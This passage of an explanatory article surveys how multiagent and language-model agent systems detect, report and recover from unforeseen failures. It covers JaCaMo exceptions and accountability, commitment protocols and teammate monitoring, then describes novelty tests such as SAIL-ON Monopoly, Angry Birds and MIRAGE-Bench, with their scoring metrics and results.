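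A contractor that is running but doing the wrong job would pass that check. Baldoni and colleagues also object that the service handles exceptions centrally, whereas the right remedy depends on the purpose of the failed work.

### Assigning the duty to raise and the duty to handle

Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio, Roberto Micalizio and Stefano Tedeschi have worked on an alternative since before 2021. They add exceptions to JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents as organisations. Designers of a JaCaMo organisation divide its overall goal into smaller goals and assign these to roles. An agent that takes on a role commits to the role's goals, and the platform issues an obligation to the agent when it is time to pursue one of them.

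Multiagent organisations usually rely on sanctions to make agents meet their obligations. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) point out that a sanction is of little use when an agent has tried its best and still failed, for example because a fallen tree blocks the only road to a parcel's recipient.

In the 2025 version, the extended platform handles an exception in five steps.

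1. Designers attach a *notification policy* to a goal. The policy contains a condition, such as the failure of the goal or a missed deadline.
2. When the condition holds, the platform obliges a particular agent to raise an exception, which works like a form with blanks to fill in.
3. The platform checks the form. It rejects an exception from the wrong agent, one that the designers did not specify, and one with missing or extra entries.
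4. Once an agent has raised the exception, the platform obliges another agent to handle it and gives that agent the completed form.
5. The handler may reset the failed goal so that the organisation can try again, or release it so that work continues without it.

The 2021 exception paper uses house building to illustrate an earlier version. If the contractor can't prepare the site, it has to report an error code. An engineer then inspects the site, and the owner tells the other companies. If the site has flooded, the engineer repairs the damage and releases the goal. If there are archaeological remains, the engineer removes them carefully and resets the goal so the contractor can start again.

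Some exceptions need no response. The windows should take two weeks and the roof up to four, and later work has to wait for both. If the fitter reports that the windows will be a week late, nobody has to act. The platform creates a duty to reorganise the work only if the delay reaches two weeks.

If the contractor just sent the engineer a message, its programmer would have to know in advance whom to tell and in what form. The engineer would also have no duty to respond, and might have no suitable plan. The extra structure is most useful when different companies write the agents, or when agents replace each other in a role.

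The 2025 article shows how a patient might report the same missed deadline to different agents, depending on whether a prescription exists. The patient should receive medicine within five days of consulting a doctor, but it doesn't arrive. If the organisation's record shows that the doctor hasn't issued a prescription, the patient reports the date and symptoms to the doctor. If the record shows that the doctor has issued one, the patient reports the date and the doctor's name to the pharmacist, who sends the medicine again if the delivery got lost, or prepares it if the order is late. If the pharmacist never received a prescription, it declares its own goal failed and raises a new exception with the doctor.

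The patient needs to know only that the medicine is missing and which of two agents to tell, not why it is missing.

### The blocked delivery with three agents

The yard robot's delivery can work the same way. Suppose the organisation has three members: the robot, a dispatcher program that assigns routes, and a human site manager who receives obligations on a tablet. The robot has to take a parcel to building C by 3 pm.

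At 2.20 pm it finds a large unknown object in its lane. It stops and gently pushes the object, but the object doesn't move. It then declares its goal failed, and the platform requires it to report the location, a photograph and the result of the push. The designers have written two handling goals. The dispatcher must find another route if one is open, and the site manager must clear the lane if none is.

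No other route is open, so the obligation goes to the site manager. She recognises a panel of roof insulation, has two workers carry it away and resets the goal. The robot then drives on. If the workers had carried the parcel to building C by hand, she would have released the goal instead, so that the robot would not set off again without a parcel.

Other failures need a different agent to raise the exception.

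| What goes wrong | Who can notice | What the report should contain | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown object blocks the lane | The robot | Location, photograph, result of a push | The dispatcher or the site manager |
| The robot's battery dies | The dispatcher, when the robot stops answering | Last known position, contents of the parcel | The site manager |
| The address is wrong | The robot, at the door | The address and a photograph of the building | The dispatcher |
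| The site manager's message that the lane is clear gets lost | The robot, which is still waiting | Time of the original report | The site manager |

If the designers had required only the robot to raise exceptions, no one would report a dead battery. So for each goal, they should ask who would notice if the agent pursuing it disappeared.

### Asking for an account

An agent may also want information before anything has clearly failed. In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021), one agent, the account taker, has the right to ask another, the account giver, what happened in a particular piece of work, and the giver has a duty to answer. The paper stresses that accountability in this sense is not blame. It also argues that sanctions can work against accountability, because an agent that has been penalized no longer has to explain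 anything.

Baldoni and colleagues define an account mathematically. They write a job as a sequence of events, such as

$$u = \text{load} \cdot \text{drive} \cdot \text{hand over}$$

and cross off each event as it happens. After loading, the remaining job is $\text{drive} \cdot \text{hand over}$. If driving turns out to be impossible, an event they write as $\overline{\text{drive}}$, the remainder becomes 0, which means that nobody can now complete the job as planned. The list $(\text{load}, \overline{\text{drive}})$ is an account of the failure.

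To make the job robust to this failure, designers add an alternative ending:

$$u \lor (\text{load} \cdot \overline{\text{drive}} \cdot \text{recover})$$

After the same two events, what remains to be done is now "recover" instead of 0. Once the recovery has happened, the job counts as finished. The paper proves that this works for larger jobs too, but the proof assumes that the recovery succeeds and leaves things in an acceptable state. A recovery can also fail. Designers can add a remedy for that failure, and another in case the remedy fails, but they have to stop at some point.

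A further proof concerns whether an account reaches the agent that needs it. For this to happen, every step must have an agent responsible for it, and the agents above must have the right to ask for an account. In a yoghurt factory, for example, the user can ask the supervisor about the filling of a cup, and the supervisor can ask the filling machine. This lets the supervisor answer reliably about work it didn't do. But if the filling machine has lost power, it can't give an account, whatever its duties are.

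Baldoni and colleagues built a version in JaCaMo for a simulated production cell in which five robots make metal plates. When a supplier reports a delay, one robot asks the feed belt how many plates are left. The robot sets production to 70% of normal speed if at least five remain and 30% if two to four remain, and stops production if there are fewer. In another example, the press slows down because a person has come near. The robot asks for the reason and the person's position, and makes an emergency stop if the person is too close. Baldoni and colleagues state that accountability adds no significant computing overhead, but they give no timings and did not measure how many failures a working factory would avoid.

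*Robust JaCaMo Applications via Exceptions and Accountability* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) recommends exceptions for failures that designers anticipated and prepared handlers for. Accountability is meant for other situations, and gives agents channels for finding out at run time what has happened. Even so, the designers of the production cell had to decide beforehand that somebody might want to know the number of plates, and a robot that needed to know whether the plates were rusty would have no way to ask. *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2024) presents both extensions as parts of one uniform approach.

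### Promises and lost messages

Other researchers build exception handling into the rules for how agents interact. Mallya and Singh (2005) describe these interactions as commitments, in which one agent promises another that something will happen. Designers rank the ways an interaction can go. For a delivery, arriving on time might rank first, arriving late with a warning second, and a refund third. If a blocked lane makes on-time delivery impossible, the agents can aim for the next outcome in the ranking.

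According to Baldoni and colleagues, Mallya and Singh handle anticipated exceptions by inserting a prepared sequence of steps into the interaction. For exceptions missing from the model, their method assembles a new sequence from a library of basic ones. This goes further towards handling unforeseen events than a fixed list of handlers. But searching the library while agents are waiting can take a lot of computing, and ranking the outcomes takes considerable work and knowledge of the domain. A new sequence can contain only steps that are in the library, so the method might produce "warn the customer and try tomorrow" but not "take the ferry".

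Christie, Chopra and Singh deal with a narrower problem, messages that don't arrive. In their protocols, agents can use the information they already have to work out which message is missing, then send a reminder or repeat their own message. If the site manager's message that the lane is clear gets lost, the robot asks again instead of waiting until evening. It doesn't need to know whether a dead radio or a full inbox caused the loss. Each message identifies the job it belongs to, so a second copy of the robot's report shouldn't bring a second team of workers. Messages that arrive on time but are wrong need another kind of check.

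### When teammates disagree

In socially attentive monitoring (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000), agents look for failures by comparing what their teammates seem to be doing with what the team has agreed to do. If teammates should be carrying out the same plan but are not, at least one of them has probably missed something. In one simulated military mission, helicopters had to land at a landmark while a scout flew ahead. One helicopter did not see the landmark and kept flying. It had no evidence of its own that anything was wrong, but it could have noticed that its teammates had landed.

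Kaminka and Tambe found that a simple method in which agents monitored only certain key teammates detected all the disagreements without false alarms, under the conditions they analysed.

Comparing agents to detect errors works only when they don't all make the same error at once. If three yard robots each miss a stop signal 10% of the time, independently, at least one misses it 27.1% of the time, but all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. Nearly every miss therefore produces a disagreement. But if low sun blinds all three cameras at once, all three robots miss the signal and keep driving, and there is no disagreement to trigger an alarm.

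A disagreement also doesn't show which agent is wrong. If one robot stops while two drive on, it may be the only one that detected the signal. Stopping all three and asking the dispatcher is safer than taking a vote.

### Agents that join, leave or change

Other agents can also cause events that the designers did not foresee. In an open system, agents unknown to the designers can join, and existing ones can leave or change their behaviour after a software update.

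An organisation with fixed roles has trouble when an agent leaves. Baldoni and colleagues' rule for issuing obligations requires every set of goals to have enough committed agents. If the only site manager leaves and nobody replaces her, the rule would stop issuing obligations for the whole delivery, including the robot's, which at least makes the gap visible. Baldoni and colleagues list changing responsibilities as future work in their accountability paper.

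An agent may also have to cooperate with teammates it has never worked with, without agreeing on a method first. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues named this problem ad hoc teamwork in 2010. A common approach is for the agent to keep a list of possible teammate types and use its observations to decide which type is most likely.

Suppose a contractor brings an unfamiliar forklift into the yard. The robot considers it equally likely to be a considerate forklift, which gives way 90% of the time, or a stubborn one, which gives way 20% of the time. If the forklift fails to give way twice in a row, the odds that it is stubborn are 64 to 1, and the robot should stop relying on it to give way.

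The same calculation is slow to detect a change in a familiar teammate. After the forklift has given way 20 times, it has to refuse 15 times in a row before the robot judges it more likely to be stubborn than considerate. A robot that counts only the last five meetings reaches that conclusion after three refusals. However, it will occasionally misjudge a considerate forklift, which has a slightly under 1% chance of refusing at least three times in five meetings.

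Neither version works well with a forklift that gives way only to larger vehicles, because that type isn't on the list. The robot would need a "none of these" entry, as an image classifier does, and a cautious way of behaving towards anything in that category.

### Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can describe a problem in ordinary sentences instead of relying on forms with fixed entries, but they don't always use this ability well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 14 ways in which teams of such agents fail. Some agents didn't ask for clarification, withheld information a teammate needed, or ignored what a teammate had told them. In each case the agents had a channel for communicating but no enforceable duty to use it. Clearer roles and better coordination helped but did not eliminate the failures.

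Recovery also requires finding the step that needs repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents failure records from 127 systems of language-model agents, in which people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The most accurate automatic methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. A supervisor that relied on such a diagnosis would often send the work back to the wrong agent. These methods used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

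These results are a reason to record problems as they occur. If an agent reports "the file I received was empty" at step 4, its supervisor doesn't have to reconstruct that fact from a long record after step 60. But an agent can report only what it notices, and one that misreads a file may pass on its mistake with complete confidence.

### Do designers have to name every exception in advance?

The most serious objection to exception handling is that it seems to require the foresight that designers lack. JaCaMo's checks make this problem worse in one respect, because they reject exceptions and report entries that weren't specified in advance. A robot that noticed smoke next to the blocked lane couldn't add this to its report unless someone had already included a place for it.

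However, designers usually know what they want a system to achieve, even when they can't list everything that might prevent it. They can therefore write policies that apply when a goal fails, whatever the cause. A policy that applies whenever a delivery is an hour late covers delays caused by a fallen tree, a horse, a flood or a newly invented vehicle. In the medicine example, too, the condition was only that five days had passed.

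Reporting the failure is still easier than handling it. The engineer in the house-building example has plans for floods and archaeological remains, but neither applies if the contractor reports a sinkhole. The engineer's task is also a goal with a deadline, so designers could attach another policy that passes the problem to the owner if the engineer doesn't finish in time. The last agent in the chain should be able to deal with problems that aren't on any list, which at present usually means it has to be a person. The report should also have a space for free text and photographs, so that the robot can mention the smoke.

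A channel for unclassified problems works only if few problems need it. Otherwise the reports pile up, as the robotaxis' questions did in San Francisco. Specific exceptions with automatic handlers are still useful for common failures because they keep the channel free for rare ones.

The channel also works only if a goal visibly fails. If someone swaps the signs on buildings B and C, the robot will deliver the parcel to the wrong door and record a success. It misses no deadline, and no policy applies. The dispatcher could discover the mistake by asking for an account, and Baldoni and colleagues allow agreements that let an agent ask at any time. But the dispatcher would need a reason to ask about a delivery that appears to have gone well, such as a random check or a complaint from building C.

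## Testing a system on events it has not been told about

An engineer who thinks of swapped door signs can program a delivery robot to check the address before it hands over a parcel. Developers can prepare for any event in a published test in the same way. The score then rises, but it no longer shows how the system would handle something its developers had never heard of. Evaluators therefore have to keep their test events secret and replace the ones developers learn about with new ones.

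### Keeping the changes secret

In SAIL-ON, some teams built agents and others built programs that changed the agents' environments. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe one of these programs, GNOME, in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. They demonstrated it in 2020 with the board game Monopoly. Anyone could download GNOME with a sample set of changes for practice, but the evaluators kept the generator for the real tests private.

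Each trial is a series of games that starts under the ordinary rules. At a point that the developers don't know, the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end of the series. In a 40-game series, for example, the change might start at game 10. The agent has to cope with the change while it plays, because its developers aren't allowed to take it out of the trial for retraining.

The change can vary from game to game. If the evaluators randomly choose three, four or five dice at the start of each game, the odds an agent has just learned for four dice may be wrong in the next game.

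The evaluators had about 45 to 50 changes for Monopoly, and they occasionally released a few they had already used to help the teams improve. At five per round, 50 changes would last ten rounds. Kejriwal and Thomas add that such tests always need some good faith. An unfamiliar field in the game's log could reveal a change before it affected play, so the teams had to agree not to look for such clues.

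The formal transformations of Molineaux and colleagues could solve the problem of supplying new test events, because a program can use them to generate endless changes. But a random change may have no effect on the task or make the task impossible, so somebody has to limit which changes the program can pick.

### Scoring detection

The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed. The usual score is the share of correctly detected trials, or CDT. Gamage and colleagues define it as

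$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} c_t$$

where $T$ is the set of trials, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent raised no alarm before the change and at least one after it, and 0 otherwise. A second score, the detection delay, is the average number of changed tasks that the agent needed before its alarm, including the one in which it raised it. Only correctly detected trials count towards the delay.

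A trial fails if the agent raises an alarm before the change, so CDT depends on how long the ordinary phase lasts. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games and never misses a change. It will score about 90% if the change comes after 10 games, but only 61% if it comes after 50.

An agent can also have a short delay even though it misses many changes. In Gamage and colleagues' Angry Birds tests, a simple program called Pig Shooter had the shortest delay but the lowest CDT of the agents scored for detection. It plays much the same way every time, so it detects few changes, but it detects those few quickly.

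Pinto and colleagues warn that a detection score also reflects how noticeable the change was. Suppose the evaluators load a die so that it shows a six a quarter of the time. In 60 rolls it will show about 15 sixes instead of the usual 10, but a fair die also shows 15 or more about 6% of the time. After 600 rolls the difference would be obvious. So an agent that misses the loaded die in a short game has not necessarily done badly.

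### Scoring performance after the change

Let $p_i$ be the share of trials in which the agent succeeds at the $i$-th task after the change, and let $n$ be the number of changed tasks. Gamage and colleagues use two averages:

$$\text{AUS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} p_i$$

The area under the success curve (AUS) covers every changed task, while asymptotic performance (AP) covers only the last $m$ tasks, after the agent has had time to adapt.

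Suppose one agent fails the first 20 of 40 changed tasks and passes the rest, while another passes 80% throughout. With $m = 20$, the first agent has a higher AP (1 against 0.8) but a lower AUS (0.5 against 0.8). The first agent might be preferable in a video game, but a robot that fails 20 times in a row may be destroyed before it can use what it has learned. *NovelGym* (2024) therefore also measures performance immediately after the change.

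SAIL-ON also measured novelty reaction performance, which its participants describe in two ways. Kejriwal and Thomas define it as the percentage change in the agent's own share of wins. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues entered an agent in the Monopoly tests. Their paper, *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), defines it as the agent's share of wins after the game changed, divided by a baseline agent's share before the change.

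The two versions can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A's win rate drops from 80% to 60% when the rules change, agent B's stays at 40%, and the baseline agent's was 50% before the change. B does better on the first version because it has lost none of its wins, while A has lost a quarter. A does better on the second, scoring 1.2 to B's 0.8.

### The Monopoly results of 2021

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent looks only one move ahead. It values the resulting position by what it would own, the expected rent it would collect and pay, and its chances of completing a set of properties. An independent team tested it in trials of 100 games, each with one secret change, against three baseline agents that the team had written.

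The evaluators used three types of change. Class novelties (CN in the results) are new kinds of object or action. Attribute novelties (AN) change a feature of something familiar, such as a rent or mortgage rate. Representation novelties (RN) change where properties are on the board and which colour sets they belong to. Each of the eight categories that the programme used later covers new classes, attributes and representations.

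| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won | Games won by the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
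| RN, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

After the hard class novelties, the agent won barely more than 25% of the games, which is the share each of four equally good players would win. This was also the only category in which a competitor won more games than the agent did. The evaluators had not told Gopalakrishnan and colleagues what the changes were. This made the test fairer, but it also made the failure harder to learn from, because they couldn't say what had gone wrong.

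After the representation novelties, the agent won at least 75% of its games while correctly detecting only 32% to 52% of the changes. This is probably because it reads properties' positions, colours and rents from the current state of the board. If someone rearranges the board, its next calculation uses the new layout, so an agent like this can play well without detecting the change.

The evaluators' difficulty grades did not predict the agent's performance well. It won more games after hard representation novelties than after easy ones, and its detection of class novelties hardly varied with the grade. Small samples may explain some of this. The detection percentages are consistent with about 25 to 30 trials in each category (90.32%, for example, is 28 out of 31). With 25 trials, a result of 32% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

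### When a change makes the task easier

Medium attribute novelties raised the agent's share of wins from 76.5% to 94.4%. Kejriwal and Thomas give an example of how a change can help. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are normally the same colour, and a player must own both before building on either. If Boardwalk gets its own colour, its owner can start building at once, and an alert player will take advantage of this.

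Adding a third die has the less obvious effect of changing how much properties are worth. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk with the next roll, because it takes a double one. With three dice, the lowest total is three, so the probability is zero. Neighbouring properties then bring in less rent, and railway stations, which are spread around the board, become relatively more valuable.

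But an agent can also win more games after a change without adapting to it. Only one player wins each game, and the three opponents follow fixed strategies, so the agent benefits if the change makes those strategies less effective. The best competitor also won more games after the medium attribute novelties, which suggests that these changes may have hurt the baseline agents.

A comparison of scores before and after the change can't separate these effects. A better test would run the same agent in the same changed game with its adaptation switched off. If it won 94% of games with adaptation and 90% without, adaptation would account for 4 percentage points, not 18. Likewise, 28.9% might be a good result if the agent would have won 10% without adapting. The HYDRA tests in the military simulators included such a comparison, but the published Monopoly results do not.

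Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, propose measuring how much a change alters the difficulty of the known task. Such a measure would at least show whether 94.4% was a high score for that change. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* takes the simpler approach of leaving out changes that make the mission easier. That avoids the problem, but it also leaves untested whether a robot notices a new shortcut.

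The scoring rule also affects the results. In the air raid that the same paper simulates, a successful mission scores 1, an aborted one 0.5 and a failed one 0. An agent can always score 0.5 by aborting after an alarm, so attacking gives a higher expected score only if the chance of success is better than even.

### Changes that an agent cannot avoid

If a test introduces a slippery patch and the agent happens to drive round it, the agent's score does not measure how well it handles slippery ground. Gamage and colleagues therefore built their Angry Birds tests by hand so that every solution to a changed task involves the change, and the solution to the matching ordinary task fails on the changed one. A program then varies the positions of the objects and adds others as distractions.

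These conditions make detection almost trivial, because the agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. Gamage and colleagues accept this because they care more about adaptation. To test detection, they suggest separate trials in which the old solution still works.

Hand-built changes can have unwanted effects. In GNOME, one option turns every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. If different players own those two, neither will sell, and the game tends to go on forever. A game that never ends has no winner, so evaluators who measure the share of wins would need a rule for stopping it.

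Gamage and colleagues tested 47 volunteers and 11 agents. The table shows AP for the volunteers and three of the agents. Two are versions of DQN, which is trained by reinforcement learning. One version keeps its original policy, and the other has an extra component for adapting to novelty. The third agent, Datalab, is a planning program with handwritten strategies.

| Change | People | DQN, original policy | DQN, adapting | Datalab |
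|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% | 37% |
| Round wooden blocks are magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 13% |
| The slingshot is on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The adapting agent got its zeros because it aims with a trajectory planner that comes with the game and assumes an ordinary slingshot and ordinary gravity. The agent could learn to choose other targets, but it could not correct the planner, so almost every shot went wrong. A robot with a factory-made navigation module that it can't adjust would have the same trouble.

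The agents had far more practice than the volunteers. The agents' AP covers the last 20 of 40 changed tasks, while the volunteers' covers the last two of four. The DQN agents also received a message when the change occurred. The adapting version beat the volunteers on magnetic blocks, but it needed more than four changed tasks to do so.

The comparison of detection, by contrast, is unfair to the agents. The volunteers correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, and Datalab, the best of the agents, in 45%. But the volunteers played only one to four ordinary tasks before each change, while the agents played up to 40 and so had more chances to raise a false alarm. A player that had a 5% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary task, never missed a change, and was equally likely to get any number of ordinary tasks would correctly detect the change in about 88% of trials under the volunteers'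 conditions and 41% under the agents'.

The volunteers also sometimes adapted without noticing a change. When the game's air turbulence was stronger than before and they had to hit the pigs directly, their success did not depend on whether they reported anything new. They probably corrected their aim after a miss.

### Language-model agents and unexpected transitions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested whether agents based on language models notice when an action has not worked. They call this an unexpected environmental transition. In their main example, an agent has to tell several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's information to Mike.

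Long tasks rarely go the same way twice, so Zhang and colleagues let agents work on tasks likely to cause trouble and saved moments when the agent had enough information to decide correctly. They gave a model the saved instructions, history and screen contents and asked for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the action fitted this information, relied on something invented or misread, or fell somewhere in between.

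After unexpected transitions, the share of actions that relied on something invented or misread ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two versions of Llama, with GPT-4o at 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models often make assumptions because conversational training encourages them to fill gaps. A made-up detail may do little harm in a chat, but an agent that assumes its last click worked may act on the wrong account.

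All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The rates don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments when agents tend to go wrong. In a sample of 160 cases, o4-mini agreed with human judgements only 76% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

A test that uses a saved moment also ends before the model can receive any sign of its mistake. In a running task, Mike might reply that he had received the wrong message, though by then the information would have leaked. Zhang and colleagues recommend tests in which the task continues, as it does in AGNI. They have also published their data, so developers can train new models on it.

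### Looking for surprises before deployment

Tests with secret events measure how well a system handles events it was not told about. Engineers also want to find the system's weaknesses while they can still fix them, and they don't need to keep the events secret to do that.

Designers can start by having the system practise in a harder environment than the one they expect it to face. A yard robot for a dry climate could practise on wet concrete, in fog and among crowds. This helps it cope if the ground, visibility or crowding is worse than expected, but practice on slippery ground won't prepare it for a sign that someone has moved.

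Developers can also take test events from the failures of other machines. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path in the Tempe crash, rather than only the exact accident. A yard robot's developers could test the same underlying problem, an object whose label keeps changing, with a worker pushing a trolley or carrying a sheet of glass. Famous failures are easy to find in reports, but developers who study only these will miss failures that have not happened yet.

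Simulation allows many more attempts and can expose failures without the loss of real aircraft. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes software that runs a series of simulated battles and can introduce a change after any of them. Some details, such as an aircraft's starting position, vary from the beginning, so an agent can't treat every difference as a novelty. When the enemy's missiles gained range in one simulated mission, an agent without any way to handle novelty kept sending aircraft along the same route, and the missiles shot them down.

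The changes in that paper include sensors that stop sending data and sensors that send false data. Both are examples of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break a component and watch what the rest of the system does. Suppose a yard robot has 10 components, and each can go silent, freeze or give false readings. There are 30 single faults, which a team could test in a day, and 405 pairs of faults in different components, which would take a simulator or much more time. There are another 3,240 combinations of three. Fault injection can test the listed faults thoroughly, but it misses any fault that nobody thought to list.

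### From games to working machines

A simulator can also cause problems. Doctor and colleagues describe planning software that engineers developed in simulation for an underwater vehicle. The simulator treated every change in a sensor reading as a meaningful change in the vehicle's situation, but at sea many slightly different readings can mean the same thing. Software built on the simulator's assumption will keep reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the vehicle may freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its operators. Before the engineers solved this by grouping the readings into ranges, the vehicle could do almost nothing useful at sea, even though nobody had introduced a novelty.

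Doctor and colleagues want to measure how much more complex one domain is than another, so that developers get some warning before such a move. They separate intrinsic complexity, which a domain has regardless of the agent in it, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its skills. They propose measures of dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. In the imaginary yard, dimensionality would reflect the thirty yes-or-no features, and sparsity would reflect how few of their 1.07 billion possible combinations the robot has experienced. Even a million different combinations would be less than 0.1% of the total.

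Some evidence suggests that complexity predicts performance. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) cites a language study in which a standard text classifier did worse as its material became more complex. However, that study concerned fixed collections of text, not agents in a changing world.

Complexity also differs from difficulty, as Doctor and colleagues point out. Complexity describes the whole range of possible situations, while difficulty describes a particular change. CartPole is a very simple domain, but a sideways force stronger than the agent's push makes the task impossible. The engineers might have used a complexity measure to predict that the sea would produce more varied readings than their simulator, but they could not have used it to predict that their planner would treat each reading as a discrepancy.

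Games differ from a working yard in other ways that favour the agent. In Monopoly it receives the correct rents and positions, whereas a robot has to work out where things are from imperfect sensors. The agent's developers know that every trial will include a change, so they can set it to infer one from less evidence than would be practical for a yard robot. Losing a game also does no harm. Results can change even between simulators, as HYDRA's did when the enemy's missiles gained range.

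A poor score in a game is better evidence than a good one of how an agent will handle unforeseen events outside the game. An agent that can't adjust its aim when gravity reverses, in a game with perfectly regular physics, will probably not manage a comparable change outdoors. Success shows only that the agent can cope when its sensors are reliable and its mistakes do no harm.

In their 2024 review, Kejriwal and colleagues argue that a fully developed open-world learner should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events as it experiences them, as the immune system does. The Angry Birds trials can't measure this because the agent returns to its initial state before each trial. A suitable test would put the same agent through a long series of different changes without a reset and check whether its performance drops less after the tenth change than after the first.

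A company could run such a test in a real yard. Once a week, someone outside the development team would secretly change one harmless thing, such as the sign on a building or the colour of the workers' vests, and record the robot's alarms and deliveries. A year would give about 50 trials, so a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
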